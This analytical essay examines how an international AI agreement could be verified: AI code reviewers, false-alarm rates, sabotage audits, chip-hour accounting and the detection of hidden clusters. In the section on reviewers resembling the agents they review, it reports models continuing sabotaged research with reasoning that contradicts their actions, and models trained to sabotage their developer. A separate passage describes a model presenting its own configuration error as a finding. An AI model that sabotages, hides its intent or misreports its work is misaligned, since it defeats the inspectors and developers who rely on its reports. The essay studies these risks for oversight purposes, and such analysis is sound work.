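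These precision figures would not carry over to an agreement. Every paper in the collection had at least one known discrepancy, while almost none of a law-abiding developer's runs would contain a violation. When Liu and colleagues tried their system on 20 recent papers, it made 45 correct reports and 3 false ones. At that rate per item, separately reviewing 100,000 runs a month would produce 15,000 false alarms a month, though the true figure might be lower because a run is smaller than a whole repository. The scientists who wrote the papers also had no particular reason to hide their discrepancies.

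#### Deliberately planted flaws

The forum post *research sabotage in ml codebases* examines deliberate flaws. The researchers made altered versions of nine machine-learning projects, each with a hidden flaw that changed the main result. They gave auditors a paper and its code, with a 50% chance that the code was an altered version. Each auditor estimated the probability of sabotage and listed up to five suspected faults in order.

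| | AUROC | Flaw named first | Flaw among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best AI auditor | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People with AI help and two hours | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |

AUROC is the probability that an auditor gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen altered project than to a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Suppose that the scores for honest and altered projects follow two bell curves of equal width. An auditor with an AUROC of 0.77 that caught 90% of the altered projects would also flag about 59% of the honest ones. If it flagged only 1% of the honest projects, it would catch about 10% of the altered ones. To catch 90% while flagging only 1% of the honest projects, like the imagined reviewer at the start of this section, an auditor would need an AUROC of about 0.995.

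Much of the difficulty came from honest research code, which is full of bugs and odd choices. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors were mostly too suspicious and usually put the chance of sabotage above 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 usually put it below 50%, even when it had found the real flaw. Inspectors therefore couldn't rely on a model's stated confidence alone and would have to set a threshold for each model using cases with known answers. One of the researchers wrote in a comment that auditors often found suspicious things easily but struggled to tell whether they were deliberate. The post also reports that AI systems can write flaws that partly evade reviewers of similar ability.

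With only nine projects, the exact scores mean little. The task also differs fundamentally from treaty review, because the auditors were looking for research that had gone wrong. A prohibited experiment may be very good research, with no faults to find.

#### Research judgement

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

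*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a slightly earlier round, in which the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low in a pilot experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person who knew the subject would probably have suspected the settings first.

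Epoch's tasks mostly involve producing research, so the scores don't measure how well the models would review it. A treaty reviewer would still need the judgement the models lacked on these tasks, because it would have to notice the one result that matters among thousands of routine ones. Hong and colleagues report that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. This is another reason to ask the reviewer narrow questions, such as whether a training program is on the approved list.

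### When the reviewer resembles the agents it reviews

AI models often favour their own output when they grade work. This would be a particular problem if the inspected company had built the reviewer, or if the reviewer had learned from the same data and feedback as the company's research agents. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more. The bias concerns quality, and a model can overrate work and still detect that it breaks a rule. But a reviewer that finds another agent's reasoning natural may also be slower to question that agent's account of what an experiment was for.

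UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether Claude models would go along with sabotage by giving them research work in which earlier actions had already begun to undermine the project. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. In most of Mythos Preview's cases, its reasoning did not match its actions. The testers found no model that started sabotage unprompted. These results suggest testing a reviewer on work that an agent of the same model family has already begun to undermine, though the 7% does not measure how often a reviewer would miss sabotage, because continuing a task is different from reviewing someone else's.

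Anthropic has tested its own audit methods on a small scale. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company and had a person, working with an automated auditing agent, look for them. The pair identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. The researchers had not trained the three models to hide the sabotage, and they conclude only that an audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. By the formula used for the acceptance test, catching three out of three supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 63%.

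Inspectors could measure favouritism directly by planting two matched sets of violations, one produced by agents from the reviewer's own family and the other by unrelated agents, and comparing the miss rates. If favouritism raised the miss rate from 5% to 15%, they would need about 140 violations in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would mean inventing many experiments, though agents could write most of the code. Even when nobody suspects favouritism, an acceptance test made up of AI-written violations could make a reviewer look better than it is. GPT-5 found 70% of the artificial discrepancies in the *SciCoQA* collection, which GPT-5 itself had written, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych suspect that this helped its score. The best auditor of the sabotaged projects named the flaw first in 68% of the versions that Claude had altered, compared with 42% of those that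 people had altered.

### From a flag to a penalty

In the example with one reviewer, 98% of the flags are wrong, so a flag can only be a reason to look further. Baumgärtner and Gurevych, whose task is much simpler, likewise advise against treating a model's reports as evidence of bad faith, because discrepancies often have harmless causes, such as a later change to the code. Scher proposes that automated systems pass cases to people only when needed.

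Suppose the reviewer flags the optimiser experiment as "unlisted program, no registered comparison". An inspector would first look for a clerical cause, such as a comparison registered under an old job number. If the inspector finds none, the company might get ten working days to reply and an order to preserve the relevant records. Meanwhile, the researcher could carry on with other work, but the company could not add the optimiser to its main training code. A company could tolerate 67 such holds a month, but with 1,018 it would probably treat the procedure as a nuisance and answer every flag with a form letter.

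If the inspector rejects the reply, the developer could appeal to a panel whose members took no part in the original finding. If the panel needs files that the developer refuses to hand over, Scher suggests search warrants, perhaps approved by an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. This is meant to keep the host from policing too leniently and foreigners from overreaching. But a strong legal power may go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but none has ever done so. An AI agreement would be safer if it dealt with most doubts through routine requests that don't embarrass anyone.

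The standard of proof should rise with the consequences. Courts rarely attach percentages to their standards, but the example gives an idea of the scale.

| Evidence so far | Chance of a real violation | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer's flag | 1.8% | A second check, with no accusation |
| An independent check agrees | 25% | Ask the developer to reply and preserve its records |
| An inspector examines the records and still suspects a violation | Over 50% | Suspend the project and monitor it more closely |
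| A panel has heard the developer's case | 95% or more | Fines, loss of access to chips, or prosecution |

Raising the probability of a violation from 25% to 95% requires evidence that is about 56 times as likely to turn up in a real violation as in an innocent case that both checks had flagged. A message in which the researcher asks a colleague to keep the comparison off the register would probably be strong enough. Unusual code would not be, because both checks have already reacted to it. A third AI model's agreement might add very little for the same reason.

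MIRI's draft leaves penalties mostly to national law, and Scher thinks they could plausibly include prison. Penalties would need to differ for late paperwork and deception. A developer that discovers its own breach should face a much smaller penalty for reporting it than for hiding it, or developers will have little reason to report. It also matters who is punished, because the person named on a job may have followed a manager's instructions or only approved an agent's plan. Scher points to American company law, which requires chief executives to personally certify their companies' accounts and makes false certification a crime. He proposes that several employees from different divisions of a company regularly sign a similar statement that it is doing no prohibited research. He considers this cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator.

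Scher and colleagues propose that states put standard pressure on one another, such as economic sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary. A government seems very unlikely to accept such measures based on an AI system's reading of secret code. It would want evidence that its own experts could examine, so a developer facing a serious accusation might have to reveal more than the review was designed to disclose.

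### Harms to researchers, and possible safeguards

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a researcher who does 100 permitted runs a month has a 63% chance of at least one false flag in any given month and is almost certain to get several over a year. With the independent second check, she would face an inquiry about once in 20 months.

AI auditors tend to flag oddities, so most flags would fall on people who try unusual methods, including some who work on AI safety. Many researchers would respond by choosing conventional projects, and the records would not show the work they avoided. Scher acknowledges that even well-meaning officials could damage permitted research by implementing the restrictions badly.

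Registering a research plan in advance would help if approval protected the researcher from later punishment for that plan. Inspectors could also publish their false-alarm rate for each field and face a deadline to either drop a case or bring it to the panel. But a developer with something to hide could exploit the deadline by submitting hundreds of odd but innocent jobs and waiting for the inspectors to run out of time.

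#### Watching scientists at work

Code review covers only what researchers write for their jobs. Scher's wider list of options includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secure workplaces that ban personal devices. Many companies and government agencies already use such software, though giving outside inspectors control over it would be new. He suggests automated analysis to protect privacy, and notes that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

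That is a good reason to concentrate on agents' transcripts, but a transcript also contains everything the researcher typed. People tell AI agents about half-formed ideas, disagreements with managers, and sometimes their health. Automated reading keeps this private only until the reviewer flags a passage and a person has to look at it. An agreement could limit flags to a fixed list of reasons, require inspectors to delete transcripts after a set time, and forbid their use in decisions about employment or visas. Compliance would be easy to check at the inspectors' office, but if a foreign intelligence service obtained a copy of the transcripts, it would be almost impossible to check whether the service followed these rules.

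Scher also lists polygraph tests for researchers and officials. He notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, but argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. As in the code review, though, there would be very few violators among thousands of researchers, so nearly everyone an unreliable test flagged for investigation would be honest.

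#### Political misuse

With 1,000 false alarms a month, an official who wanted to silence a critic at an AI company could usually find a flag against the critic's team without inventing a violation. The official could then pursue that flag and ignore the rest. A government could do the same to a foreign-owned competitor.

Reducing false alarms is the most direct safeguard, since it leaves fewer pretexts. The agreement could also require inspectors to handle flags in a fixed or random order and to record why they dropped any of them, so an outsider could see whether they had singled anyone out. Scher's international judge would add a check before any search. These measures would not restrain a government willing to ignore the agreement's procedures at home, where it controls the police and probably the courts.

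Scher and colleagues think the risk of authoritarian abuse is smaller under their agreement than on the present course, where more powerful AI could give governments better tools for surveillance, propaganda and repression. Whether they are right depends on how well the safeguards work in the countries with the weakest courts. Only the United States and China would sit on the draft's Executive Council at first, so a scientist wrongly accused by either government might have no higher body to turn to.

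## Finding research that was left out of the records

An AI reviewer can judge only the work that inspectors give it, so it can't assess off-record research, meaning work left out of the records. A team at a declared developer might run an experiment on the company's own chips without logging it, or a group that has declared nothing might work at a site the inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues also treat these as separate problems. Inspectors can compare what the chips at a known data centre did with what the developer reported, but for an unknown site they have no report to compare, and the difficulty is finding the site.

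### Comparing records with one another

A developer that omits an experiment from one record usually leaves traces of it in others. If the two runs from the optimiser experiment were missing from the experiment tracker, the job log would still show 384 chip-hours under the researcher's name, and her forty lines of code would still be in the repository. An AI reviewer could check a whole company's records for mismatches like these every night.

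Gaps in numbering can also reveal missing runs, provided the tracker numbers runs sequentially. If run 4,830 follows run 4,811, 18 runs are missing. Most of them probably crashed immediately or were tests that somebody deleted, so the agreement could require a one-line entry for every deleted run, with its author and chip-hours. Trackers that label runs with random strings would have to switch to sequential numbers. If the inspectors hold daily hashes of the log, nobody can renumber the runs afterwards without detection.

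Researchers usually have failed attempts before they find a method that works. In the earlier example of overnight research, an agent tried 40 changes to an optimiser and dropped 37. If a new optimiser appears in the main training code with a step size of 0.00037, and the records contain no trials of other values, somebody probably tuned it elsewhere. The reviewer could estimate how many attempts similar changes took at the same company and flag any change with far fewer recorded attempts. Some of the flagged changes would be innocent, because the researcher may have found the method in a paper or learned it in a previous job. Scher also suggests comparing a company's records with what it releases, which could expose a product that the recorded research doesn't explain.

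Staff time and spending give a rougher check. A researcher whose code, documents and messages account for only two days' work a week may be ill, busy managing other people, or working on something unrecorded. Scher notes that companies already use network activity and entry-badge logs to find employees who secretly hold a second job. Inspectors could also check the accounts for payments to outside cloud companies. Renting eight H100s for 30 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $11,500. Even a payment that small for an AI company should correspond to a project.

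These comparisons work best against a few employees acting alone, who rarely control the job log, the payroll and the badge system together. If senior managers are directing the unrecorded research, they could falsify all the records consistently. Inspectors would then need a measurement that doesn't come from the company.

### Balancing the chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart describe a method for finding undeclared work that they call "compute accounting". Inspectors count the chips in a data centre and calculate how much computing the chips could have done. They then check the work that the operator declared, partly by repeating some of it, and add up the computing it used. If the declared work used nearly all the capacity, too little remains for a prohibited training run.

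This suits large training runs, but finding a small experiment requires much more exact accounts. A cluster of 10,000 H100s supplies 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. An experiment that used eight of the chips for the whole period would take 5,760 chip-hours, or 0.08% of the total. The optimiser test took 384 chip-hours, or about 0.005%. To detect even the larger experiment, inspectors would have to account for each chip's time to within about 35 minutes a month on average. A software update or a faulty cable can easily stop a chip for longer than that. If inspectors tolerated 2% of chip-hours being unexplained, 25 experiments of the larger size could fit within that 2%.

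Honest developers' accounts may be off by far more if they are in FLOP. Scher and Thiergart explain that chips often discard intermediate results during training to save memory, then calculate them again when needed. An operator might therefore declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A third of the chips' work would be missing from the accounts, about 400 times the share that eight chips out of 10,000 could do.

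Accounts in chip-hours avoid this error, because a chip is busy whether it is doing a calculation for the first or second time. But they show only that a chip was working, not what it was working on. Baker and colleagues suggest adding sensors such as power meters to existing data centres and comparing the readings with the declared work. They list predicting how much power a given piece of AI work should draw as an unsolved problem.

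A meter on each server would be much more useful than a single meter on the building's supply. Good commercial electricity meters are accurate to between about 0.2% and 0.5%, so a meter for the whole building could not reveal eight chips among 10,000. H100s usually come eight to a server, so with a meter on each server, inspectors could find one that ran heavily for a month while the job log listed it as idle. They would still need to repeat some of the work, or review its code, to learn whether a busy server was running the job recorded in the log.

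Scher suggests that software could also classify what chips are doing from signs such as power draw and memory use. Cloud companies already offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. A prohibited optimiser test would be harder to detect, because it looks much like a permitted one, while mining differs a great deal from AI training. Scher accepts that most realistic definitions of prohibited research would be too complicated to enforce this way. A ban on all new training would be easier to enforce, because the software would only have to distinguish training from running finished models.

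### How little computing power a discovery needs

An error of 0.08% would hardly matter if useful research always took thousands of chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) investigated whether it does. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers described their methods in detail. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models for the original paper. Where the paper gave enough detail, Barnett also worked out the combined speed of the chips.

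About half of the innovations needed no more than roughly 8 H100s, or 10^21 FLOP. The experiments behind the original Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine, whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Nine innovations took almost no FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and so didn't require training a whole model. Some of those nine did need many chips at once. ZeRO, which divides a model's training among the memories of many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

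An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so eight of them reach 10^21 FLOP in 3.6 days. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets people keep up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites, as long as they don't link or move groups of chips to get round the limit. Sixteen H100s could supply 10^21 FLOP in under two days and 2 × 10^23 in a year. By Barnett's figures, all but one of the 36 innovations used less FLOP than that yearly total. The draft also requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. A prohibited experiment could therefore stay within the limits on chips and training, and break the rules only because of its subject. Scher says he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world.

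Barnett's figures could be too low or too high. Papers describe the experiments that worked, so the totals leave out failures and early exploration. But the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to economise. Barnett expects that people under a strict cap would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and look for innovations that need less computing. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and any methods companies have kept secret.

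The computing used has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used more than negligible FLOP. Of the eight innovations from 2024 on Barnett's list, the one that used the least computing used nearly 3 × 10^21 FLOP. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, which would put typical research well beyond a 16-chip cluster. However, Barnett thinks the growth came at least partly from researchers having more chips, so it is hard to say how much of the computing in the 2024 papers was necessary.

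### Catching a discovery when someone uses it

Since many ideas fail at scale, a secret team would eventually want to try its method in larger runs, and nearly all of the largest clusters would be monitored. Scher's proposed review of training code could therefore catch the method there, even if nobody had found where the team invented it. He considers this one of the most valuable checks available.

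The reviewer would need a list of the methods that existed when the agreement began. Otherwise a company could claim it had invented an unfamiliar optimiser years earlier and never published it. Inspectors could test such a claim if every declared developer had deposited hashes of its repositories on the first day.

This review would still miss training at a hidden data centre, and a secret discovery makes hidden training easier. At the speed assumed above, 100 H100s would need 289 days for a run of 10^24 FLOP. A method that needed a tenth of the computing power would let them train an equally capable model in 29 days. A reviewer that looks for new methods might also miss better training data. Scher lists data review as a separate check and warns that improvements in data could be difficult to define and detect. Some discoveries improve how finished models run, so they would never appear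 in training code.

So it matters a lot how large a data centre can be before other countries notice it. Scher and colleagues rate methods for finding clusters of different sizes. The table shows their ratings for checks between states and how long each cluster would take to complete a run.

| H100s | Time for 10^21 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Methods rated very useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 days | 5 years | Compulsory reporting, sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
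| 100 | 7 hours | 289 days | The same, plus inspections |
| 1,000 | 42 minutes | 29 days | The same as for 100 |
| 10,000 | 4 minutes | 2.9 days | All of these, plus satellites and electricity monitoring |

The row for 1,000 chips is the most worrying. A cluster of that size could train a model at the draft's upper limit in a month, but its chips would draw only about 0.7 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a factory. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to be somewhat useful for finding clusters of this size, but not reliable. Complete sales records would help, but the same report estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even if the number were only 100,000 and inspectors traced 99% of them, 1,000 chips would remain untraced.

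In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that analysts could roughly estimate the FLOP a site performed from the electricity it used, but that the estimate may be accurate enough to catch only large violations.

### When AI systems can do the research

Automation would make a hidden site easier to staff, because the project could do without most of the rare experts whom governments can watch. Scher adds that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than people, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

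*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems use experimental computing power, the resource a small hidden site would have least of. Its eight open-ended tasks resemble work at frontier companies, such as choosing pretraining data or modelling human preferences. The system under test planned experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI programmer, the same one in every test, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. At least two of the study's 24 human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

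Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly for the expert's pay. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

These results are a problem for chip-hour accounting. One 40-hour attempt uses 1/180,000 of the chip-hours that 10,000 H100s supply in a month, and the eight unlogged chips in the earlier calculation could complete 144 attempts in that time. If a project that took human experts 5,760 chip-hours showed the same gain, Opus 5.5 would need about 2,500, or 0.035% of the cluster's monthly capacity. To notice it, inspectors would have to account for chip-hours more than twice as precisely.

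The tasks were easier than frontier research in some important ways, though, because they gave quick, clear scores and fitted on one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. They also gave the models a problem to solve, and didn't test whether the models could choose a good one. None of the 540 model submissions they examined contained a component new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so the tasks may have offered little reason to invent anything. The quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 14.6 months, which is much slower than the improvement in their efficiency.

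AI models still seem to be weak at choosing what to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that the researchers agree with one another 77% of the time. Anyone running a secret project today would probably still want a few good scientists to set its direction, but might need far fewer people to carry out the work.

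A hidden site would also need a capable model and the chips to run it. In the TasteVal experiments, at most $100 of the $282 was spent on the H100 that ran the experiments, and most of the rest paid for the AI models that planned and coded them. A hidden site would have to supply that computing power itself or use somebody else's.

If a lab used another company's AI system for research it left out of its records, inspectors would have a chance to notice. Scher suggests software that reads the prompts, outputs and tool use of AI systems on monitored chips and flags prohibited research. Many AI companies already screen for other forbidden uses. But people can disguise their requests. Running a model also takes few chips, so Scher thinks the method would give high confidence only if it covered almost every relevant cluster.

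Governments could also restrict the models themselves. Scher mentions capping code at 5% of a new model's training data and setting a maximum score on tests of AI research ability. Another option is chips that run only approved models, though he notes that similar controls on copying films and software have a poor record. None of these measures removes models already in circulation, and Scher and colleagues say that governments can't realistically stop people from using models whose weights developers have released. Even if a company keeps its weights secret, Scher doubts that its security would withstand a well-resourced state.

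### Whistleblowers, interviews and deterrence

Because small sites are so hard to see, Scher ranks whistleblowers first among his methods for finding covert projects, followed by intelligence work, then interviews, then search warrants and inspections. The ranking is informal and based on costs as well as effectiveness. Whistleblower programmes rank high partly because they are cheap, familiar and hard to abuse.

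The more people know about a project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each person independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 87% with 100 people (1 − 0.98^100) and 10% with five. Replacing most of a secret project's research team with AI agents would therefore make a report much less likely. Some outsiders would still have to know something, because, as Scher and colleagues point out, a data centre involves hardware sellers and the technicians who install its cooling. However, these people might not know what the chips were for.

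Financial rewards can persuade more people to come forward. The SEC, the American financial regulator, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which three people shared $83 million for exposing how the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. A government that ran a secret AI laboratory would be unlikely to pay a fine, so an agreement would need another source of rewards. Scher and colleagues also worry that states would see such payments as bribing their citizens to defect.

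Their draft relies more on protecting whistleblowers, who would receive asylum and safe passage along with their families. It would also exempt reports of violations from secrecy clauses in employment contracts. These protections would do little for someone who can't leave the country or contact the inspectors safely. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews, which would give employees a chance to speak without having to seek anyone out.

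Interviews can also reveal lies, mainly by comparison. An inspector could ask ten colleagues separately what the team worked on in March and compare their answers with the job log. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview a facility's staff. Baker and colleagues consider interviews simple to set up but of uncertain value, because the outcome depends on how well the people involved can lie. If AI agents did most of the research, inspectors would have fewer people to question.

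Criminal penalties would also make fewer people willing to take part. Scher speculatively estimates that they would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency would shrink to about 12% with 10% of the effort (3^0.1 ≈ 1.12) and to about 1% with 1% of the effort. At 12% a year, a tenfold gain would take about two decades.

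That would be slow enough for a long halt if people did the remaining work. But if AI systems made the remaining 10% ten times as productive, progress would return to its old speed. The work that continued might also be concentrated in state projects, whose staff would have their government's permission. Scher suggests that national leaders publicly declare such work a serious offence even when a superior orders it. He cites a 1973 order in which the CIA director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

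### Intelligence and challenge inspections

Intelligence agencies can start with the companies and researchers they already know about. Scher mentions evidence from intercepted communications, informants, and financial records that show someone renting chips or hiring specialists. Unknown groups are harder to find. He thinks AI research would be harder to detect than earlier weapons programmes, because its only conspicuous physical inputs are chips and data centres, and research needs relatively few of them. Scher and colleagues expect a determined agency to notice most large projects, but say a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

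Some people who continued prohibited research would reveal it by publishing. A stop in publishing can also be a clue. In 1942 a Soviet physicist guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb after noticing that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. An AI system could look for similar changes among thousands of researchers, though many would have stopped publishing because they had complied with the agreement and ended their research.

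A state can gather intelligence without anyone's permission, but it often can't show the evidence to others without exposing its sources. Baker and colleagues count the difficulty this creates for third parties among the main disadvantages of intelligence gathering. An inspection that follows up on a secret report could let other countries see the evidence for themselves.

Under the draft agreement, any member could ask for a challenge inspection when it had credible information about a site. The host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Those searches matter because a server with eight H100s would fit in a van, although nobody could empty a large data centre in a day. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, which could be enough to follow up good leads but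 would be far too few to search for small clusters at random.

The inspectors would be best at determining whether a building contains undeclared chips. They would have more trouble proving what the chips had been used for, particularly if someone had erased the code.

The draft's voting rule may be a greater obstacle. Every member of the Executive Council would have to consent to a challenge inspection, so the United States or China could veto one at a suspected site on its own territory.
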